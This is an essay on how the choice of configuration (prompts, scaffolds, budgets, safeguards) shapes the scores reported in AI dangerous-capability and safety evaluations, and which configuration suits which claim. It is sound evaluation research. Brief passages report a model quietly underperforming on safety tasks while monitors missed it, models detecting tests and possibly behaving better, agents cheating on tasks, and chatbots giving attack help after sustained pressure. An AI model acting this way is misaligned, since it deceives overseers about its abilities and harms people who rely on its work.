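# Which configuration to report in safety and dangerous-capability evaluations

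## What is a configuration, and which ones can a report describe?

Before a new AI model is released, developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The evaluator gives the model tasks that stand in for steps toward a real attack, such as breaking into a computer network, and counts how many it completes. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and which protections to add.

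A model is a file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Weights do nothing on their own, so someone has to write the instructions that precede each task, choose the tools, limit how long the model may work, and decide whether the filters against misuse stay on. The *configuration* is everything the evaluator sets around the weights, and it can move a result from near zero to alarming. An evaluator who publishes a score has therefore also chosen a configuration to report, even if nobody writes it down.

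### Capability and propensity

Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, that a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The UK's AI Security Institute described a test for such a skill in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and had three OpenAI models try to break into it without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

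This is a test of *capability*, meaning what a model can do when someone makes it try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a similar definition from philosophy, under which a system that would reliably succeed at something if it "tried" has that capability. The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Only performance can be measured. A model that refuses a task performs badly on it but may still be competent, so a low score alone does not show whether the model cannot do the task or just did not do it.

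*Propensity* is what a model tends to do in a given situation. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) asks a model whether it would prefer $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. Any current model can do that arithmetic, so its choice shows how risk-averse it is. A very reckless model goes for the $500, and a model that is slightly too cautious takes the $10.

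The two kinds of test also use different mathematical models. In the usual model of a capability test, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Greater ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only between the limits b₁ and b₂. For the money question, those limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion.

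Propensities also depend on the configuration, perhaps more obviously than capabilities do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends this work to further traits, describes using system prompts to shift a model across a scale from −3 to +3. The highest score over many configurations is fairly easy to interpret for a capability, but for a propensity it may mostly reflect the prompt's instructions.

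Organisations define safety evaluations differently. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves "safety eval" for tests of propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "safety evaluation" for tests of both propensity and capability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice calls for AI providers to look at propensities as well as capabilities.

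### The parts of a configuration

- The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model reads before any request. Rewording it can change whether the model complies and how well it grasps the job.
- Sampling settings govern how the model picks its words and, in many models, how long it reasons first. More reasoning usually raises scores and costs more, while a higher "temperature" makes answers vary more from run to run.
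- Tools are outside functions such as a web browser or a program that executes code. Adding one lets the model carry out a step that it could otherwise only describe.
- The scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop, giving it tools and managing its memory. A better one helps the model recover from mistakes and keep track of a long job.
- The token budget caps the text that the model may read and write during one attempt. A larger budget leaves room to try other approaches, and on some tasks the score keeps climbing as the budget grows.
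- The number of attempts matters if any success counts. A model with a 10% chance on each independent try succeeds at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.
- Safeguards are refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop harmful use. With them off, the model attempts tasks that it would otherwise have refused or that a filter would have cut short.
- Extra fine-tuning is further training, which can remove refusals or sharpen a skill. Strictly speaking it alters the weights, but it belongs on the list because the evaluator adds it to a finished model.

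Evaluators can't control some parts of the configuration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because they compress it or shorten its context window. Answers also vary even at temperature zero, which might be expected to remove randomness.

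Safeguards can differ between users of the same model. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. It also gave vetted cyber defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as "two configurations" of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable, the version for general use.

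A single document can also mix configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives results on malicious requests for the model as a coding agent, without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. The same paragraph gives a score for planning a covert influence campaign, which comes from a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Each configuration suits its test, but the two results can't be combined to describe one model, because no single configuration produced both.

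*Elicitation* is the work of finding a configuration that brings out a model's full performance on a task. The AI Security Institute's checklist for its researchers covers designing prompts, building scaffolds, using tools correctly, and fixing egregious failures. NAAIMES uses the word a little more broadly, to mean bringing performance to whatever level the question requires, which need not be the upper limit. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how a customer-service bot ordinarily behaves still has to make sure that a badly formatted prompt isn't lowering its performance.

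### The test environment is something else

A configuration describes the model's side of the test. The other side is the environment, which consists of the network to attack, its defences, and anything the evaluator left inside it. Both affect the score and are easy to conflate in a report.

In Zero Energy, the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which is a fact about the configuration, and it notes that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's account of the test, adds two facts about the environment: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A reader who wants to know what a criminal could do with the public version has to adjust for the disabled safeguards. Applying the results to a well-defended company requires a separate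 adjustment for the absence of a security team. The test does not provide either adjustment.

The security firm Irregular describes a similar case in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and wrote an attack that ran its own code inside the affected process. But the browser's content sandbox, a barrier that contains this sort of attack, was switched off for the test, and Irregular notes that the flaw alone would not give complete control of an ordinary browser. Irregular calls this arrangement a "configuration", as engineers normally would, but in this report it counts as part of the environment because it concerns the target.

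The distinction matters because different people control the two sides. Attackers pick their own prompts, scaffolds and budgets, developers set the safeguards, and the owner of a network decides how well to defend it.

### Four ways to summarise one function

Let s(m, c, t) be the chance that model m, in configuration c, succeeds at task t. The environment is part of t, so the same network with and without guards counts as two tasks. S(m, c) is the average over all the tasks in a test, which is the percentage usually given in a report. For a given model, S still depends on c, and an evaluator has four main ways to summarize S across configurations.

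| Choice | What it describes | In symbols | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | What an ordinary user or developer gets without changing anything, safeguards included | S(m, c₀) | The developer's choice of c₀ |
| Best-found result | The highest score after a search with a stated amount of effort | max S(m, c) over the configurations tried | The evaluator's skill, time and money |
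| Worst-case configuration | The most dangerous result within a declared set A of allowed configurations | max S(m, c) over every c in A | Where the evaluator draws the edge of A |
| Configuration distribution | The spread over the configurations in real use | S(m, c) for each c, with weight w(c) | How people use the model |

In the table, a higher score means more danger, but on a test of how often a model refuses harmful requests, the worst case is the lowest score.

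The best-found result can be lower or higher than the result of the worst-case configuration, though the two are easy to confuse because both are maxima. Suppose an evaluator's threat model (a description of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources) covers people who reach the model through its public interface. The set A then contains every prompt, scaffold and budget that those people could supply, and no configuration with the safeguards off. If the evaluator tries fifty members of A, the best result is a lower bound on the worst case, aside from sampling noise, because an untried member might have done better. If the evaluator switches the safeguards off, the configurations tested are outside A, and the best result may be higher than anything these users could reach. A reader can tell whether the best-found result is likely to be below or above the worst case only if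 the evaluator declares A.

The maximum can also understate what an attacker could achieve by switching between configurations. Suppose one scaffold solves tasks 1 to 30 out of 100 and another solves tasks 21 to 50. Each scores 30%, so the maximum of S is 30%, but an attacker who can switch between them solves 50%.

### One model, three scores

Suppose a hypothetical model is tested on 100 cyber tasks. At default settings it solves only 6%, mostly because it refuses. With safeguards off and a simple scaffold, it solves 22%. After a long search and with a large token budget, it solves 41%. The model's score therefore depends on the configuration tested.

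All three figures are correct values of S, each for a different c, so "its score" is meaningful only when c is specified. The default-settings result is 6%. The evaluator can report 41% as the best-found result if they also state how long the search took and what it covered.

The worst case depends on A. If A includes people who have the weights and can strip the safeguards, the worst case is at least 41%. If A includes only users of the public interface, it is at least 6%, but the three runs don't show how much higher it could be. Finding out would take a search for prompts that get past the safeguards. For the distribution, suppose that 95% of real use happens at default settings, 4% in the configuration with the 22% result and 1% in the configuration with the 41% result. The weighted average is about 7%, close to the default result of 6%, even though the model is several times more capable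 in one use in twenty. This is a reason to report the spread as well as the mean.

The 22% figure is higher than what the public gets and lower than what the evaluator already knows to be possible, so it measures neither. The gap between 6% and 22% also doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards, because the evaluator added a scaffold at the same time.

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that AI safety evaluations are experiments and that readers should treat them that way. One of her examples is a drug that slows growth in two lines of lung cancer cells. The result holds for those two lines but may not hold for a third, or in a living animal, and this isn't a flaw in the experiment. Similarly, asking someone to name the capital of Laos gives different evidence about their knowledge of geography than asking them to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Batalis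 suggests asking of any evaluation what it measured and what claims that supports. The invented model's 6% supports a claim about ordinary requests to the public product, on tasks like these, but not the claim that the model is bad at hacking.

People want such numbers for three purposes, which call for different configurations. One is to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a level at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger protections are required. If the threshold is 30%, the invented model is above it or well below it depending on the run. Another purpose is to compare models. A rival that scores 15% at its default settings beats the invented model's 6% but loses to its 22%, and only the comparison with the 6% is like for like. NAAIMES advises scoring all models identically in every case, but accepts that prompts and settings may have to differ when the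 aim is to see each model at its best.

The remaining purpose is to say what a model can or cannot do. The run at 41% shows that the model can solve the tasks it passed, but does not show that the other 59% are beyond it, because this evaluator's search may have missed a configuration that solves them.

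## What does a test at default settings show?

Most people who use an AI model open an app and type a request, without ever changing the settings. An evaluator who tests at default settings does the same thing many times and counts the replies that could cause harm. The count describes the product as most people use it, so it is good evidence for some claims about safety and poor evidence for others.

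### The case for defaults

The main advantage of testing at default settings is realism. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a memo from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four consumer chatbots as the companies deploy them, looking for the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. They put the same request to all four and found four levels of protection. Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, Anthropic's Claude refused every version, and OpenAI's ChatGPT fell in between. Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before the underlying model could respond. A test of Meta's weights alone would miss that block, which is the safeguard that matters for members of the public.

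Default tests are also cheap, and outsiders can repeat them without the company's agreement, using only an account and a list of requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots this way and found that eight were typically willing to help users plan violence, according to NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings*. A company can't easily blame such a finding on unusual settings. But it can change the product the next day, so the same test may later give a different result.

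### Which default?

One set of weights is usually available through several routes, each with its own default settings. In the table below, an API is the interface programmers use to send requests to a model from their own software.

| Route | What typically surrounds the weights | What a default test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The company's system prompt, filters, account rules and built-in tools such as web search | A claim about what the public meets |
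| Bare API | Whatever filters the company runs on API traffic, with no system prompt or tools unless the programmer adds them | A claim about what a developer starts from |
| Coding product | A long system prompt, a scaffold, and tools that edit files and run commands | A claim about what the agent does on a user's computer, as well as what it writes |

The differences can be large enough to change what a result means. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 leading models identical prompts about biological research and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6 to 78 times after accounting for the small number of models. The paper attributes this mostly to the access path rather than the weights, because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code. The finding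 is therefore evidence that Anthropic's API refuses many biology questions, but not that Claude would refuse them if accessed another way.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no single API default. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 commercial endpoints serving six such models with copies that the benchmarking company ran itself. Of these endpoints, 24 scored statistically below the reference. Some hosts compress the weights or cap the length of answers, and sometimes they introduce bugs. The index measures accuracy on tasks such as tool calling and scientific reasoning, so it gives no direct evidence about refusals, but an evaluator would be unwise to assume that these changes don't affect them.

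Evaluators can run the same benchmark with different defaults. SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard runs it with no system prompt, while the original evaluation used two, according to AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page from a Stanford lab. The setups differ more for HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The leaderboard sends each request directly, but the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and has a different model judge the answers, according to AIMS's *HarmBench*. A leaderboard run with no system prompt is a reasonable stand-in for a bare API but a poor one for a consumer app.

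For coding products and other agents, a chat test can miss the harm. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, took 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models with tools in a sealed environment. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 29.5% of cases the model refused in the end but had already taken an action. Anyone reading only the final message would count those cases as refusals.

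Runs that opened with a tool call ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, against 2.1% for runs that opened with text. The tool call may not have caused the compliance, since a model already likely to comply probably calls a tool sooner. Arena also supplied the environment, so the numbers don't measure any vendor's product. They are still a good reason not to assume that an agent refuses as often as a chatbot built on the same weights.

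### What a refusal leaves open

A refusal is weak evidence about a model's ability, as one experiment illustrates. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the knowledge of four models of the time, but had no versions without safeguards. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry related to dangerous capabilities, mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter flagged as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

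OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with 10–15% of the unsafe requests, but o1 scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. The multiple-choice questions plainly showed a difference in knowledge that the refusal rates did not. The exact figures don't matter much, because 10–15% of only 39 requests is about four to six answers, and recognising a correct option doesn't show that a model can guide someone through laboratory work. The models are also old.

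A weak answer is also poor evidence of weak ability. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI found that the model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

Refusals can also be unstable. Arena ran every request five times on each model. On average, the models complied in 15% of runs, but they complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests. For the most permissive model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. If every run had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the model would comply at least once in five runs about 95% of the time. The actual figure of 68.3% is much lower, which suggests that the model refuses some requests consistently and complies with others nearly every time. An average over single runs doesn't show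 this difference between requests, but someone with a particular harmful request cares about the chance that the model will comply with that one.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four widely used chatbots for *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). All four chatbots refused at first when their safeguards intervened, but as the conversation continued, all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO reports one case per chatbot, so its test shows that this can happen but not how often. In the Canadian audit, which covered its own set of harms, roughly one in three sustained attempts ended with harmful content.

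These testers used ordinary products but were unusually persistent. Default settings fix the developer's side of the configuration but not how hard the user tries, so a refusal rate measured on single questions supports claims only about single questions.

Even when the evaluator copies an ordinary user faithfully, the model may notice the test. *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the auditing organisation Apollo Research found GPT-6 Astra voicing a suspicion of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for the previous generation. The article also describes tests in which a DeepSeek model showed such awareness in 77–95% of cases where the safety conflict was obvious, but in 25–67% when the evaluators presented the task as normal engineering or research. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a default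 test will overstate how safe default use is. These percentages don't show the size of that effect.

### Results before and after mitigations

Because a default result is such weak evidence of ability, Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish it alongside a result from a version without safeguards (which they call "mitigations"). The *pre-mitigation* model refuses nothing, and developers may have to train this "helpful-only" version specially. Testing it estimates what an adversary could do with unrestricted access, for instance after stealing the weights or removing refusals by fine-tuning. The *post-mitigation* model has its refusal training and filters in place, and testing it estimates what someone could do through the product.

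Bowen and colleagues treat both results as lower bounds, partly because someone may later find a new way past the safeguards, and recommend leaving a safety margin. They combine the two results as follows.

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably after mitigations | Often complies after mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found before mitigations** | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before a more capable model |
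| **Dangerous capability found before mitigations** | May be safe through a restricted API, if the company protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

With only one of these results, a reader can't tell which of two cells a model belongs in. A model with a high refusal rate could be harmless, or it could be dangerous and must never leak. A high score without safeguards rules out open weights but doesn't settle whether a restricted API would be acceptable. In the chemistry study, if 60% on the multiple-choice test counts as dangerous, o1 belongs in the bottom left cell, and GPT-4o, with similar knowledge but a 50% compliance rate, belongs in the bottom right. If the threshold is 80% instead, no model counts as dangerous, though GPT-4o's safeguards still look weak.

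One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't do the harmful task or that it reliably refuses to, so it need not measure both. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help people plan, by showing whether the safeguards will be good enough for the next model and what happens if they fail. The objection seems fair for a single release of a clearly incapable model. It is much weaker for a capable one, because the case for safety then depends on the safeguards, and nobody can judge how much harm a failure could do without knowing what the model can do without them. Another objection is that a helpful-only version is worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues accept the risk and propose strict limits on access.

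Post-mitigation results also need more than ordinary refusal rates. The paper recommends testing whether people can get around the mitigations, in addition to the other two kinds of evaluation. GAO's four chatbots illustrate the need for this, because they would have seemed to belong in the left-hand column if judged only by their first responses.

Bowen and colleagues rarely found both results when they reviewed company practice in early 2025:

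- Google tested only the post-mitigation version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities. It wrote that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rates.
- Anthropic did roughly the opposite with Claude 3 and 3.5. It tested a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often that version refused, and reported whether it crossed certain thresholds.
- Meta published one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1, which left unclear which version it had tested. Some of the models it described as "without guardrails" in cyber tests still refused requests.
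- DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for V3, and Alibaba only a cursory one for Qwen-2.
- OpenAI compared both versions in its system card for o1, with figures and a description of the methods.

Outside evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation models through APIs, possibly because they couldn't get anything else.

Some models now get the kind of independent test that was missing in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, and Anthropic has outside groups test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. 新智元 reports that results from outside organisations are now close to obligatory in the system cards of frontier models. But companies can withdraw access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that neither company would let the UK institute test its new models,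 though the institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

It's less clear that companies now report matched pairs, in which only the safeguards differ. The mixed results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 come from different tests, so they aren't a matched pair. Regulation may push companies further toward such comparisons. The second draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, and developers of frontier models must carry out evaluations and adversarial tests. A company could do all of that without publishing a before-and-after comparison.

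### A safety index built on defaults

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones of the same type. It combines versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as offensive cyber, child safety and chemical or biological weapons. For now it leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context.

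The score is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on the refusals. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Nine of the models in *RefusalBench* refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Subtracting the harmless rate from the dangerous one gives Grok 4.20 at least 92 points and Kimi K2.6 at most 9. A single combined score still doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, so a reader choosing a model needs both rates.

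Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own APIs, including any filters, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. It aims to copy how a "motivated actor" would access each model, and such a person would be unlikely to add a filter to an open one. They could also fine-tune away the model's refusals, but the index doesn't test that. A closed model may therefore score better than an open one because of its filter, even if it would refuse no more often without it.

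Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model from blocks by the API. This helps because refusal behavior that comes from training is present in every product built on the same weights, at least until someone removes it, while a block is part of one company's service and may not apply when a customer reaches the same model through another host.

The adversarial part keeps the developer's settings and changes the user's prompts to test whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. At least one other part also began as an adversarial test. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety because they thought existing benchmarks tested safeguards too gently. The index as a whole tests default products, or bare weights, against users who sometimes try to get around their safeguards.

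A test at default settings also tests refusal, which is only part of safety. Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They found three factors behind the scores, and strictness of refusal was separate from truthfulness. A model can score well on refusal and still mislead people who ask it ordinary questions.

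### When the default is the right thing to study

A test at default settings understates what a determined attacker could get from a model, but it can still reveal serious problems, as when eight out of ten chatbots helped to plan violence. Many harms also need no attacker, such as when a voter types a question and believes a false answer. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

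For these voters, a search for the best configuration would give the more optimistic result. A skilled evaluator could probably lower the error rate with a better system prompt, more reasoning and a better search tool, but the result would describe a product they don't have. Testing with the safeguards switched off would be equally irrelevant.

The same applies to people who turn to chatbots for help. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used one for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*. To learn how these users fare, an evaluator should test the apps they use, with the settings they have. The test should include long conversations as well as single questions, because someone in distress may talk for hours. How much weight to give the long conversations depends on how people use the app.

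The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports how agents behave on ordinary tasks separately from how well their safeguards resist attack. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on these tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The same model scored 5.7% for chemical misuse, which is the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards within one attempt. These figures matter to different people. A customer who has asked for working code needs the first, because even the most thorough attack on the chemical safeguards would not show how often the agent cheats.

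## When does a failed search show that a model cannot do something?

GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy network. It may be incapable of doing so, or it might have succeeded with a better scaffold, and the failures alone don't show which. A single break-in would have shown that the model could do it.

A model can succeed at a task without having the capability being tested. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and an agent may cheat or find an easy route that the task's designer overlooked. Once the evaluator has ruled these out, a single success shows that the model can do the task, but without further assumptions, no number of failures shows that it can't.

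Developers still have to argue from failure, because it is often their reason for releasing a model without stronger protections. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) calls this an "inability argument". Besides the failure itself, it needs four premises:

1. The tasks stand for the real danger, so a model that fails them could not do the harmful thing either.
2. The search was at least as good as one that a relevant user would make.
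3. The model was trying.
4. Methods will not improve much before someone tests the model again.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers must state assumptions like these openly for regulation to be effective. It also points out that developers don't know what their systems can do before testing them, and sometimes still don't know afterward.

### Do the tasks stand for the danger?

Failing a test is the best evidence that a model can't do a harmful job when the test is an easier part of that job. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a human expert several hours, covers some of the skills needed for AI research. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on it, so Google reasoned in 2025 that the model probably couldn't automate or greatly speed up the research as a whole. A good score wouldn't show that a model could do so, since it might still lack the other skills.

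Failure on one part of a task shows that a model can't do the whole task only if that part is necessary. In some of Google's hacking tests, the model attacks simulated servers on its own. Google takes failure on these tests as evidence that the model can't carry out a whole attack by itself, but accepts that it doesn't rule out help to a human attacker, who might use the model for steps that the tests leave out.

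*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that companies often don't explain how their results support their conclusions. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to its danger threshold but still below it, without explaining how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

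### How evaluators search

A wide range of methods can bring out more of a model's ability, and some need much more access than others.

| Method | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Better prompts, for example asking the model to plan or split up the task | Anyone |
| Tools | Anyone who can connect the model to software |
| Agent scaffold | Anyone who can write or download one |
| Several answers, keeping the best | Anyone who can recognise a good answer |
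| Several copies of the model that debate or criticise one another's work | Anyone who can pay for the extra computing |
| Fine-tuning | People who have the weights or a fine-tuning service |

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research estimating that elicitation methods improve a model about as much as training it with 5 to 20 times as much compute. A failed search that doesn't use these methods may therefore reflect the abilities of an older, weaker model more closely than those of the model being tested.

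The institute's protocol is meant to make the search less haphazard. Researchers first choose a baseline configuration, to measure how much each change adds, and decide what kind of analysis to do. They then run a pilot, which can expose a broken tool before they spend money on the full experiment. They tune prompts and scaffolds on different tasks from those in the final test, check for differences between the two sets, and make sure that no answers leak across. They also record methods that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

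The protocol also asks researchers to find and fix egregious failures. Suppose an agent finds the secret file it was sent to steal but reports the contents in the wrong format. It scores zero, even though a real attacker could simply read the file. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, advises reading transcripts to see how common such spurious failures are. Fixing a format error is harmless even during the final test if the evaluator treats every run alike, but giving the agent a better plan at that stage would mean tuning on the test tasks.

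The fewer test runs a company reads, the less it can find. For its hacking tests, Google looked at at least one successful run from each environment, or a failed run if none had succeeded. A successful run can reveal cheating, but it does little to explain why other runs failed.

### Two scores that moved

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In one part, the model has to find an input that overflows a program's memory and changes its output. Meta gave the model the source code and required a bare answer in a fixed format, with no room to reason. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

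Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the setup was unrealistically hard. In June 2024 they reported results for the same model with room to reason, a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter. They also reran the original prompt.

| GPT-4 Turbo, average score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
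| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model was OpenAI's and the scores include partial credit, but the account people often give, that Meta's score rose from 5% to 100%, is otherwise roughly right. In the table, extra attempts alone raised the score only to 0.20, all of it from partial solutions, while reasoning and tools raised it to 0.71 on the first attempt.

Even this search was a poor one for weaker models. Glazunov and Brand had kept their prompt close to Meta's and did not tell the model that it needed to exploit a flaw in the program. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The tools had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 0.19 to 0.21, and they expected the added sentence would have helped it too.

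However, a higher score doesn't always mean more ability. In another part of the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 over 20 attempts with tools, but some of the programs had an unintended, easy way to crash them. With that flaw removed, the score was 0.55.

None of this made the models dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still had to improve substantially before they could matter to security researchers' daily work. So Meta may well have been right about the danger, but the low scores didn't support its conclusion.

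In the other case, Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of about 0.15 on RE-Bench, and later about 0.72 after counting several attempts. The model card, as updated on 9 May 2025, gives 0.73, on a scale where 1 is a good human-written solution. METR, the research group behind the benchmark, credits the best of several runs within a total time limit, and the model card attributes the correction to this methodology.

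The model and the conclusion stayed the same between the two figures. The corrected card still bases its claim of inability on the model's "poor median performance". The median shows what a user can typically expect from a single run. AI researchers can usually do better by starting many runs and keeping the best, since it is easy to tell which script runs faster, so 0.73 is the more relevant score for them. That is still below the human-written solution's score, and Google may have been right that the model fell short of its threshold, but its argument should have addressed the higher score.

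Different evaluators can also get different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.51 in METR's evaluation and 0.21 in Anthropic's. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. The two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. These cases are from 2024 and 2025, and they don't show how large such gaps are today.

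### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts at a task. The chance that it fails 60 times in a row is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, and an evaluator who saw only those failures might report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

If all n attempts fail, the evaluator can report an upper bound on the model's success rate, which is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. For 60 attempts that is about 5%, and an attacker with a 5% chance per try would almost certainly succeed within 100 tries. Ruling out a 2% success rate takes about 149 failures in a row. To show that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 10% chance of any success, the evaluator would need around 2,800 failures in a row.

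Few evaluators can do that for tasks that take an agent hours. They can make the task easier and see how easy it must be before the agent succeeds, or look for partial progress in the failed runs. An agent that reaches the last step in 10 of 60 runs is more concerning than one that never gets past the first step, even though both score zero.

How many attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the threat model. A hacker knows at once whether an attack worked and can often retry cheaply, unless the failed attempt alerts the defenders. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks and expensive materials to learn that they were wrong. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends many attempts where the threat model allows them, as in coding.

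Anthropic once had another reason for counting a task as passed if any of ten tries succeeded. It expected that a model that passes 10% of the time could easily be improved to pass far more often. On that view, a rare success matters even if an attacker gets only one try, because the attacker may use a better scaffold or a model with more fine-tuning. Stein-Perlman agrees with the reasoning and criticises Anthropic for later giving its models a single attempt on AI research tasks.

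### The lucky configuration

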